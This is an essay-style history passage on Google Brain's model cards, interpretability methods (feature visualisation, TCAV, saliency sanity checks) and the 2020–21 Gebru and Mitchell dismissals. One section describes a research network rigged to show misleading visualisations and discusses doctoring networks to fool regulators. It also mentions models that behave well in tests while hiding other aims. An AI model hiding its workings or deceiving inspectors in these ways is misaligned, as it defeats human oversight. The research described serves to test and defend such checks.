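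The format has nevertheless spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards and found that they had a moderate effect on model downloads. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) built on the format to propose documents that would meet the European Union's rules on AI. Google DeepMind publishes model cards for Gemini, and Anthropic publishes much longer "system cards" for its Claude models. These cover bias as well as tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, so a format that an ethics team designed to expose unequal errors is now also used to report severe risks.

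### Feature visualisation

Model cards describe a model's external behaviour, whereas researchers use feature visualisation to try to see what its parts respond to. An image classifier contains many thousands of units, simple functions that each produce a number, called an activation, for a given picture. A researcher picks one unit and searches for the picture that produces its highest activation.

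*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) is the best-known account of the method. Chris Olah was at Brain, and the other two also worked at Google. Others introduced the basic idea in 2009, and these three worked out how to make much clearer pictures.

The search starts from random noise. The computer calculates how the unit's activation $a(x)$ would change if each pixel of the image $x$ changed slightly, and then nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it. In its simplest form, one step is

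$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \nabla_x a(x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the nudge. This resembles the method for making adversarial examples, except that the attacker raises the network's error and the researcher raises one unit's activation.

Because of this resemblance, an unconstrained search usually finds a mess of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the unit but never occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues suppressed these patterns by slightly shifting, rotating and resizing the image at every step, so that only patterns that survive small movements could build up. They also changed how the computer represents the image to stop fine detail from dominating. They made most of their pictures by running the search for 2,560 steps.

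Google's announcement, *Feature Visualization* (2017), suggested that GoogLeNet processes images in stages, detecting edges first, then textures, patterns and parts of objects.

Single pictures can mislead, however. One unit produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers asked for several pictures that differed from each other, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Ordinary photographs supported that reading, since the unit also responded to a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that combinations of units might make more sense to study than single units, though they admitted they had almost no idea how to choose the right ones.

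In 2018 Olah and Satyanarayan announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a follow-up to *Feature Visualization*, and released Lucid, a free software library that let other people make pictures of what parts of a neural network respond to. The method became popular, but six years after *Feature Visualization* came out, researchers showed that it was less reliable than it had seemed.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network that produces misleading pictures under feature visualisation. They took a unit that responds to feathers and added a small detector that distinguishes photographs from artificial images. The altered unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but during visualisation the detector switches it to a different unit, and the picture shows a doughnut. They could also make the picture show the Mona Lisa. Altering every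 unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Few people would sabotage a network like this, so their test on an ordinary one is more important. They compared how GoogLeNet processes real photographs of a class, such as cats, with how it processes the visualisation for that class. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, it processed the two about as differently as it processes photographs of cats and aeroplanes. They also proved that knowing which input excites a unit most is not, in general, enough to predict its response to other inputs.

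Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, two of the five authors, worked at Google DeepMind, and Kim had come from Brain. The five still thought the pictures were useful for suggesting ideas, but advised against using them to confirm one. Olah and colleagues had warned in 2017 that the method would never give a full understanding by itself. The later work showed a more serious problem, which is that the pictures can misrepresent how a network handles real images.

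### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that measures whether an idea people already understand, such as stripes, affects a model's answers. With feature visualisation, by contrast, a researcher picks a unit and tries to guess what it means. The paper lists no affiliations, but Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019) credits TCAV to Kim and her colleagues at Google Brain.

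Suppose someone wants to know whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures. About 30 examples of a concept can be enough.
2. Run them all through the classifier and record the activations in one layer. Each picture becomes a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit.
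3. Find the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept vector $v$ is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
4. For each zebra picture $x$, calculate whether a small move in the direction $v$ would raise the classifier's output for "zebra".
5. Count the share of zebra pictures for which it would. That share is the TCAV score.

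The quantity in step 4 is the sensitivity

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of activations for the picture and $h$ turns activations into the output for "zebra". The gradient $\nabla h$ records how much that output changes with each activation. In a layer with only two units, suppose the gradient is $(2, -1)$ and the stripes vector is $(0.8, 0.6)$. Then $S = 2 \times 0.8 - 1 \times 0.6 = 1$, which is positive, so the picture counts. If 90 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive $S$, the score is 0.9.

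The score measures how often a concept shifts the answer in one direction, not how strongly, so a weak but consistent influence can score close to 1.

Any set of pictures gives some vector, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation with different random pictures, typically 500 times. They kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5, the score expected from a concept with no effect.

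On two widely used classifiers, TCAV confirmed that red mattered for identifying fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also found that "female" mattered for aprons and one racial group for ping-pong balls, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise sex or race. Google's *At I/O '19* (2019) presented the method to the public as a way to find such biases, using the example of a model that associates doctors with men.

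To check the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. In some versions the captions were often wrong. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched these measurements.

They also showed 50 people saliency maps of the same networks. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. Participants correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment tested only two kinds of map, and experts might do better than the online workers it used, but it shows that a plausible map can easily create false confidence.

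A more modest medical trial applied TCAV to a model that graded diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV suggested that the model was giving weight to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease, and the doctor the team consulted said she would like the model to give it less weight. The finding was a useful clue to the error, but the researchers did not correct the model to see if it improved.

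Later researchers found weaknesses in the method. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed that the vector for a concept can have different effects in different layers, pick up related concepts, and depend on where in the picture the concept appears. If most of the striped examples are also red, the "stripes" vector may partly represent red. In a skin-cancer example, such mixing made the explanations impossible to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues still recommended the method, with checks in several layers and on related concepts. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes deliberate attacks on the method that produce absurd explanations, such as that corgis are important for recognizing honeycombs.

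Concept vectors were still widely used in 2025. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that researchers had studied their limits comparatively little, and examines how much a vector varies with the random pictures in step 1. Kim has also used concepts to learn from machines as well as to check them. One such project extracted new ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to people.

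### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Saliency maps were popular well before TCAV. Many looked convincing because the bright pixels tended to trace the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether the maps depended on the model at all. The paper lists Google Brain and the University of California, Berkeley as its institutions. Kim, Hardt and Ian Goodfellow were also among its six authors, and Adebayo did the work as a Google AI resident, a trainee researcher.

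A network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, contain everything it has learned. In their main test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights with random numbers, starting from the layer nearest the answer and working back, and made a new map at each stage. A map that explains what the network has learned should change drastically once that learning is gone.

In a second test, they trained a network on data with shuffled labels. The network could memorise the false labels, but it did no better than chance on new pictures. A map that explains how pictures relate to their correct labels should look very different for this network than for one trained on those labels.

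Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, so they could not have shown what the network had learned.

Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, for example, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture, so the product is zero wherever the picture is black, whatever the network has learned.

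Some of the saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. People who expected an object's outline to matter could easily take either image for an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that in medicine, an explanation that stays the same when someone assigns diagnoses to scans at random does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

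A map may change with the weights, and so pass the tests, but still mislead people about the model's reasons. SmoothGrad, a method Kim had helped develop, changed substantially in the label test, yet it was one of the two methods that Kim and colleagues had shown to people who then did little better than guess. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a later review, adds that the numerical measures of change sometimes disagreed with what people could see in the maps.

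The idea of a sanity check has lasted better than several of the methods it was meant to test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a new kind of image model and runs the weight test on its own maps. Geirhos and colleagues cited Brain's sanity-check work when they designed their check for feature visualisation. This work may be the part of Brain's interpretability research that matters most for safety, because a false explanation can be more dangerous than none.

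### Interpretability at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

After he left Google, Olah continued to study units that respond to unrelated things, such as the one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. When single units mix ideas, researchers have to look for combinations of units that don't. In 2024 Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity of one of the company's Claude models into millions of directions, many of which had a recognisable meaning. When the team strengthened the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. In 2025 the company used related methods to trace some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

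Like a concept vector, each of these is a direction in the space of activations. Kim and colleagues chose a concept and looked for its direction, whereas Anthropic's method finds the directions first and people then work out what they mean. Not having to choose the concepts first matters for safety because nobody can list in advance every dangerous concept a model might have learned.

Google DeepMind released a large set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models in 2024. In March 2025, its interpretability team reported that the autoencoders did worse than simple linear classifiers at recognising harmful requests, and made work on them a lower priority. These classifiers draw a flat boundary between two sets of activations, as in step 3 of TCAV. The older, simpler approach may therefore be better for finding a danger that researchers can already name and give examples of.

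### What this had to do with long-term risk

Brain's fairness research addressed harms that were already happening, which had little in common with the dangers that worried DeepMind's founders. Hardt and colleagues wanted creditworthy people to get loans, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted buyers to know which people a model would work poorly for. Their work shows that a Google lab could do influential research on such harms without DeepMind's mission.

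Interpretability is harder to classify. Researchers who worry about advanced AI came to see it as central because a capable model might behave well in every test and still pursue aims that nobody intended, which only its inner workings might reveal. By 2017, Brain was developing methods for looking inside real networks, which also help with the lack of concrete understanding that Legg had complained about in 2011.

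But most of the people involved gave other reasons for the work. Kim told Quanta Magazine that interpretability has two branches. In one, researchers study the network scientifically. In the other, where she had mostly worked, they try to understand a model just well enough to use it safely. She compared this to a chainsaw, which people can use without knowing how the motor works if the manual warns them of the dangers. Her examples were doctors and cancer tests. Her long-term worry was that people might abandon AI altogether if they couldn't understand it, which is almost the reverse of Legg's.

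Olah was the partial exception because he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems*, but *Feature Visualization* says only that there was a growing sense that people needed to be able to understand neural networks. By 2023 the context had changed, and Geirhos and colleagues opened their paper with the public call for a pause on giant AI experiments. They also discussed whether a company could use a doctored network to fool a regulator.

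Doctors, engineers and regulators had ordinary reasons to want explanations, and their needs were enough to start interpretability research at Brain. Those needs gave the lab much less reason to ask whether a model might be hiding something, the question that made interpretability so important to people who shared Legg's fear.

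## Why did Google's two Ethical AI leads lose their jobs in 2020–2021?

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google Brain's Ethical AI team. Gebru's employment ended on 2 December 2020, after Google told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Google says she resigned, but she says she was fired. On 19 February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, accusing her of taking confidential documents out of the company.

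Google most probably objected to the paper because it criticised a technology the company was building into its products. Gebru then lost her job within a day because of how she fought the order. It is harder to establish whether Google would have treated a white man the same way.

### The Ethical AI team

Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016 to work full-time on the harms of machine learning. A system she had trained at Microsoft described a pale-skinned figure as a "person" and a dark-skinned one as a "Black person". In late 2017 she formed a small AI ethics research team at Google, according to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), the most detailed account of the affair.

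Gebru joined her as co-lead in September 2018. Gebru was already well known for a study of commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The services were almost always right about white men but made many mistakes with Black women. Her concerns about AI also differed from those of DeepMind's founders. After a 2016 conference where she counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees, she wrote that she was worried about insularity and arrogance among AI researchers, not "machines taking over the world."

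The team grew to about a dozen people. Gebru and Mitchell reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran Brain researcher whom both came to see as an ally. Google had several other teams working on what it called responsible AI, but they were more closely tied to its business priorities. The Ethical AI team had more freedom to choose its questions, including whether some kinds of AI should be off-limits. It also hired social scientists, which was unusual in a lab full of computer science PhDs. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the team read 300 applications by hand, so that recruiters couldn't filter out certain groups, and hired two people.

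The team mainly did research, but it also changed some of Google's products. Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that suggests short answers to emails, tended to use "he" for engineers. A team member raised this quietly with one of the feature's engineers, and Google later stopped Smart Reply from using gendered pronouns. The team also helped to persuade Google to restrict face recognition. Microsoft and Amazon had for years sold face recognition services that customers, including police forces, could use for almost any purpose. Google's service recognised only public figures, and Google offered it only to carefully vetted media companies. These restrictions are better evidence of the team's influence than the pronoun change, because Google gave up possible revenue to its competitors.

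Other work met resistance from the start. Managers held up Google's first paper on fairness for months while they debated whether the company should publicly discuss discrimination by software. Judging by Simonite's description, this was probably the paper on equality of opportunity by Hardt and colleagues. Mitchell's first paper at Google was about detecting smiles equally well in people of different races and genders. She had chosen smiles partly because they were a cheerful subject, but she still had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers about how to mention gender and race. When product teams wanted safeguards, she sometimes wrote the code herself because Google did not regularly provide engineers for such work. Gebru recalled that publicity and policy staff had "watered down" earlier results.

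The fairness paper was delayed two years before Gebru arrived. Google's managers were already nervous about this kind of research, even from computer scientists writing about bank loans, so the later dispute can't have been only about her personality.

Gebru and Mitchell also criticised Google as an employer. Two months after she started, Gebru joined a company-wide walkout over sexual harassment and complained on an internal mailing list about "toxic men" and the lack of senior women. Dean and a personnel officer called her in to discuss it. Mitchell told Dean that unfair performance reviews had held back her pay and promotion. Dean let Mitchell change supervisors, and Google promoted Gebru. In 2019 the two women and two colleagues circulated a document alleging that people in Google's research teams used women as "punching bags".

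### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything about the ethics of large language models. She had not, so they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of her team. Only four names appear on the published version, one of them the transparent pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to the acknowledgements, an employer required some of the seven authors to remove their names. Bender later named all seven in the slides for a talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022).

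In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues used evidence from earlier studies, not new experiments, to ask whether language models had become too big. The largest models had grown enormously in about two years. BERT, which Google had built into its search engine, had 340 million parameters, or weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, and Google's Switch-C, from January 2021, had about 1.6 trillion.

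One of their concerns was energy use. They cited a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that training one model, including an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Bender and colleagues also asked whether the people harmed by climate change benefit from these models. Rising seas threaten the Maldives and floods had hit Sudan, but companies were not building comparable models for speakers of Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

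Bender and colleagues argued that a huge collection of web pages is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the sample worse. The makers of one data set removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly related to sex. This removes pornography and some hate speech, but also pages that gay and transgender people write for each other. When a data set is too large to document, nobody can find out what a model has learned from it. Bender and colleagues therefore recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can document.

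They also thought that the race to build larger models was drawing researchers away from better ideas. Language models had achieved record scores on tests of understanding, but partly by exploiting accidental clues in the questions. In their view, researchers learn little from such scores about how to build a machine that understands language.

The "stochastic parrots" in the paper's title are language models, and "stochastic" means governed by chance. According to Bender and colleagues, a language model joins sequences of words from its training data based on how likely they are to go together, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning and may trust text for which nobody is accountable. In 2017, for example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Extremists could use a model to fill a message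 board with posts from imaginary supporters, and an attacker could get a model to reproduce personal details from its training data.

Later evidence has weakened the paper's claim about meaning more than its other claims. Newer models have solved mathematical problems that were new to them, and researchers have found that even a small model trained on board-game moves keeps track of the state of the board. But Google objected to other parts of the paper.

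### Google's objections

Dean put Google's case to staff the day after Gebru left. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces his message and one of hers. He complained that the paper had been shared only a day before its deadline, although Google requires two weeks for review. He also said that it described the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research showing "much greater efficiencies", and that it raised concerns about bias without taking account of recent work on reducing it.

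The complaint about notice is true but weak. Vice reported that the authors submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day. However, according to a letter from Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group, approvals usually came just before the deadline, and 41% came after it. The group was campaigning for Gebru, but Dean acknowledged in his email that the paper had approval when the authors submitted it for publication. VentureBeat (2020), reporting on the same letter, dates the first approval to September and adds that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed the paper. On either date, the approval came weeks before the order to withdraw.

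People at Google also knew about the project well before that order. Gebru wrote that she had told the publicity and policy staff about it before the authors began writing, and had received only requests for updates from them in two months. When she told Dean about the draft, he replied that the subject was outside his expertise but that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

Dean's complaint about energy has some substance. The estimate of 284 tonnes came from an unusually wasteful procedure, in which a computer tries out many network designs. By Strubell's figures, training a version of BERT once produced about 650 kilograms, less than 1/400 of that amount. The published paper gives both cases, but a reader could easily take the larger one as typical. The draft did cover efficiency, however. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* reports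 that it had 128 references, including several to work on making models smaller and cheaper. The draft argued that such efforts had not been enough.

The same reporter found that the draft cited work on measuring bias, but Dean had complained that it left out work on reducing bias, so his objection may have been correct. The published version does not show whether he was right, because it includes revisions from January 2021.

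Even if Dean was right about both gaps, the normal remedy is to add references. The authors had more than a month before the final version was due, and Bender said she was "very open" to suggestions. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's exit, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*.

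By Gebru's account, the list of faults that Google's managers drew up in November criticized the paper for treating some topics casually and for painting too bleak a picture of the technology. The managers also claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Dean later told the press that the paper made valid points but had gaps that stopped Google from being "comfortable putting Google affiliation on it", as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. This fits the order Gebru received, which would have let Bender publish the paper as long as no Google names appeared on it, so Google was protecting its name more than it was trying to keep the argument from the public.

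### From the first meeting to the last departure

- **September 2020:** Forty Google employees meet to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible-AI teams attend, but nobody invites the Ethical AI team. A product manager leads the discussion of ethics.
- **8 October:** The paper passes internal review.
- **19 November:** Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research and Bengio's boss, tells Gebru that product leaders and others find the paper unacceptable. She gives Gebru until 27 November to withdraw it or remove the names of the Google authors.
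- **26 November:** Bengio reads the list of faults aloud to Gebru, because Kacholia has told him not to send it. Gebru spends Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply, which she sends the next day.
- **30 November:** Kacholia asks her to confirm that she has carried out the order.
- **1 December:** Gebru sends Kacholia her conditions. She also sends an angry email to an internal mailing list, Brain Women and Allies.
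- **2 December:** Google ends her employment.
- **16 December:** Her former team sends Pichai, the chief executive, a list of demands.
- **20 January 2021:** Google announces that it has suspended Mitchell.
- **18 February:** Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, takes charge of Google's responsible-AI teams.
- **19 February:** Google fires Mitchell.
- **By June 2021:** Bengio has left for Apple after 14 years of AI work at Google.

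### Did Gebru resign?

In her email to Kacholia, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave after taking time to prepare her team. The email was still private when DatacenterDynamics covered the dispute, so its contents are known from the two sides' accounts.

Dean's and Gebru's accounts largely agree. Dean wrote that Gebru had demanded the names and exact feedback of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and that she would otherwise leave and "work on an end date". Gebru said she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday. Neither claims that she resigned on the spot.

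Kacholia replied that Google could not meet the conditions and added, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She said this was because parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". A company that is only accepting a resignation doesn't need to cite misconduct. Gebru learned the news when a member of her team messaged to ask if she had resigned. Her manager, Bengio, did not know of any resignation.

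Vice reported that California law treats a worker as fired if they say they will resign by a certain date and their employer removes them at once. Gebru does not seem to have named a date, so the rule may not fit her case exactly. In ordinary language, though, "fired" is the more accurate word, because Gebru had threatened to leave later if certain conditions were not met, and Google made her leave immediately.

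Gebru's message to the mailing list was provocative. "Stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference," she told her colleagues, referring to documents about diversity. She wrote that women made up about 14% of the organisation's hires that year, while Bengio had hired 39% women despite having "zero incentive" to do so. She complained that Google had given her feedback on a paper through a confidential document she wasn't allowed to see. She also mentioned that lawyers for her and a colleague had once threatened to sue the company.

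Dean described Gebru's message as telling hundreds of people to stop work on critical diversity programmes. That was partly fair, because she did call the programmes pointless. But she also proposed an alternative, holding leaders accountable and looking for ways to put outside pressure on Google. Many companies would object to a manager writing that to staff, whatever they thought of her research.

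### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell believed that sexism and racism had contributed to Gebru losing her job. She wrote a script to search her company email account for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources inside Google. The search set off a security system, and Google locked her out. A month later it fired her for "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents. Her lawyers responded that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

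Both accounts could be true. Google had a specific accusation against Mitchell, which it had lacked against Gebru, and companies do dismiss people for copying confidential files. But Mitchell was collecting evidence about Google's conduct and had publicly accused it of interfering with research. No public evidence shows how Google treated other employees who broke the same rules, so it is impossible to tell whether it treated her more harshly because of her complaints.

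### The sensitive-topics review

Google began tightening its control over research months before the dispute. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) describes a new review procedure that, according to three employees, started in June 2020. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and publicity staff before taking up certain subjects, in addition to the ordinary review for problems such as leaked trade secrets.

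The list of subjects included face analysis, software that judges people's feelings, and any sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. It also covered China, Iran, Israel, religion, the oil industry, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and studies of bias in Google's own services, which were central to the Ethical AI team's work.

Reuters found three papers that Google had asked researchers to soften:

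- **Recommendation systems, such as the one YouTube uses.** A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though without hiding "the real challenges". A draft had warned of disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. The published paper states that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness. It does not mention YouTube or credit any Google researchers.
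- **Understanding foreign languages.** After a request from reviewers, the authors toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.
- **Memorised training data.** Researchers had found that a language model could reproduce personal data and a page of a Harry Potter novel. They removed a passage on how this might break copyright and privacy law, after more than 100 emails with reviewers.

Nicholas Carlini, the Google researcher who later co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, made a similar complaint in an internal email. He objected to company lawyers' changes to a paper involving large language models, and compared the edits to "Big Brother stepping in". He wrote that they played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's own technology. His description fits the paper on memorised data, so this may be the same case rather than a fourth.

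Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through the sensitive-topics review, or whether that review produced all three edits. The cases are still a useful comparison, because each paper contained something awkward for Google and was published after its authors changed the wording. Gebru expected the same treatment, but when she asked Kacholia what to add or remove, she got no answer.

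Dean defended the company's record, pointing out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. He also said Google was improving its reviews because too many checks "can become cumbersome". With that many papers, it is hard to argue that Google suppressed ethics research in general. The known interventions are narrower and mostly concern Google's own products or the legal risks of its technology.

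### Protests and changes in 2021

By 15 December 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition calling Gebru's removal "unprecedented research censorship". Her former team demanded an apology, her reinstatement and a new vice president in place of Kacholia. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2020), they wrote, "We have lost trust in her as a leader." Nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Pichai. David Baker, a director who had been at Google for 16 years, resigned in protest.

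The conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Simonite reported that Luke Stark, a University of Western Ontario researcher who studies AI's social effects, refused $60,000 in Google funding. When he applied, Stark had seen the Ethical AI team as a strong example of what researchers inside a company could do. In May 2021 Dean admitted that Google had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

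Google made some concessions. Fortune reported that the reorganisation moved these researchers from Kacholia to Croak, who is Black and had earlier asked Gebru for a copy of the paper. Croak reported to Dean, so Dean kept overall control. Bloomberg reported that Google also promised to grade executives on diversity goals and hire more personnel staff, and that Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit.

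Google instead moved to restrict researchers' freedom to publish. Dean told researchers to expect firmer guidance on the company's "research goals and priorities". A source at Google told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Google said it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would hire more. But it had removed both leaders of its most independent team and placed their researchers in a larger organisation with tighter rules.

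### Explanations

Many of Gebru's supporters believe that Google suppressed the paper because it threatened a profitable technology. Google's search business, which used BERT, took in $26.3 billion in one quarter of 2020. Product leaders were among those who objected to the paper. One employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. The edits to the three other papers, which began in the summer of 2020, before the dispute over Gebru's paper, show the same concern with Google's products. In May 2021 Google announced a larger role for language models in search.

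Google's concern for its image best explains the order to withdraw the paper, but it does not explain the rest. The paper was mild, and one academic who read it called it "middle of the road". Dean had encouraged Gebru to think about the risks of language models. Other researchers at Google said they could usually work through managers' objections. A company that cared only about its image would have asked for a few softer sentences and avoided firing a famous critic.

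Google's explanation, which concerns conduct and process, has some support from people with no obvious reason to defend the company's leaders. One researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm". In the summer of 2020, a colleague praised a new text generator on a mailing list. Gebru replied that such systems could produce racist and sexist language, and when others ignored her warning, she accused them of a common and toxic pattern. The researcher said the argument that followed made some people wary of raising certain subjects near her. Gebru accepts that it became heated but thinks it did some good. Google also said that managers had kept their feedback secret because they feared she would spread it around the company.

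The timing partly supports Google, because Gebru lost her job a day after she emailed the mailing list, and Kacholia cited that email. But Kacholia had ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper twelve days before the email, so Gebru's conduct the week she sent it can't explain the order. Managers also provoked much of the conflict by refusing to tell Gebru who objected to the paper and why.

Gebru and Mitchell both blamed discrimination. Gebru said she was the first Black woman to work as a research scientist at Google. When she was about to become a manager, Bengio had to ask her, on behalf of his superiors, whether she knew that managers could be fired. She asked others who had become managers at her level, and none had faced anything similar. Both women also said they were left out of meetings and denied credit for their work.

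This evidence comes mostly from the two women and people close to them, which is usual in such cases because few others see what happens. A good comparison would be a white male researcher who wrote an equally awkward paper and an equally angry email, but no such person has come to light. The nearest example is Carlini, who sent colleagues a long, hostile email about interference with a paper and was still at Google later in 2021. But he did not threaten to resign or attack the company's diversity programmes. Discrimination is also hard to separate from the dispute over conduct, because much of what annoyed Gebru's colleagues was her complaints about racism and sexism. That same week, Fortune reported that the federal labour board had accused Google, in a separate case, of using dismissals and intimidation to suppress activism among its staff.

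Some people at Google suspected a turf war, in which other responsible-AI teams with better connections to product managers thought Gebru was intruding on their subject. Two of those teams attended the September 2020 meeting without hers, which is consistent with this theory. But nobody has shown that a rival team asked for the paper's withdrawal, so this theory has the least evidence. Simonite could not find out who made the decision.

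How much the affair reveals about DeepMind depends on which explanation is right. If commercial interest was behind the order, closeness to products is an important confounder in comparing the two labs. Brain's models ran inside Google's search engine, whereas people at the company often assumed that DeepMind's ideas might never reach a product. DeepMind published its own paper on the risks of language models a year later. If its researchers had an easier time than Gebru, their distance from the search business could explain that just as well as the founders' mission.

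## Did Google Brain hold back its own chatbots?

By January 2020, nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google had a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. The company did not let the public use it, and later withheld a much stronger successor and an image generator. Brain researchers built the first chatbot and the image generator and helped build the second chatbot, so this kind of restraint evidently did not require a founding safety mission. But the chatbots' main developers wanted to release them, and Google's executives refused.

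### Meena

The first chatbot, Meena, began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. By 2020 he was at Brain, as were his ten co-authors on the Meena paper, which he signed as Daniel Adiwardana. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. The network learned to predict what comes next in a conversation and used those predictions to write replies.

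To compare Meena with people, the team paid workers to judge whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks. The second question was necessary because a trivial program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to everything else made sense 70% of the time. None of its replies were specific, so the average of its two scores was 35%.

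Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people talking to each other and 56% for the best of four existing chatbots. One of its replies was an improvised joke that horses go to "Hayvard". But the conversations had at most 28 turns, and the score did not measure whether replies were harmful. The team's only safety measures were removing offensive messages from the training data and using a classifier to filter out potentially sensitive or toxic replies. They did not report how well the classifier worked.

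*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), Google's announcement of the chatbot, suggested uses such as practising a foreign language. But 9to5Google (2020) reported that the company offered no public demonstration because of concerns about safety and bias, and said it might release the model later.

The developers wanted at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given GPT-2, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager and co-author of the Meena paper, said that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness. Nemade had worked on the chatbot they blocked and had left Google by the time he spoke, so he had little reason to make their motives sound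 better.

### LaMDA

Noam Shazeer, a Brain engineer and co-inventor of the Transformer, joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, trained on nearly 40 times as many words.

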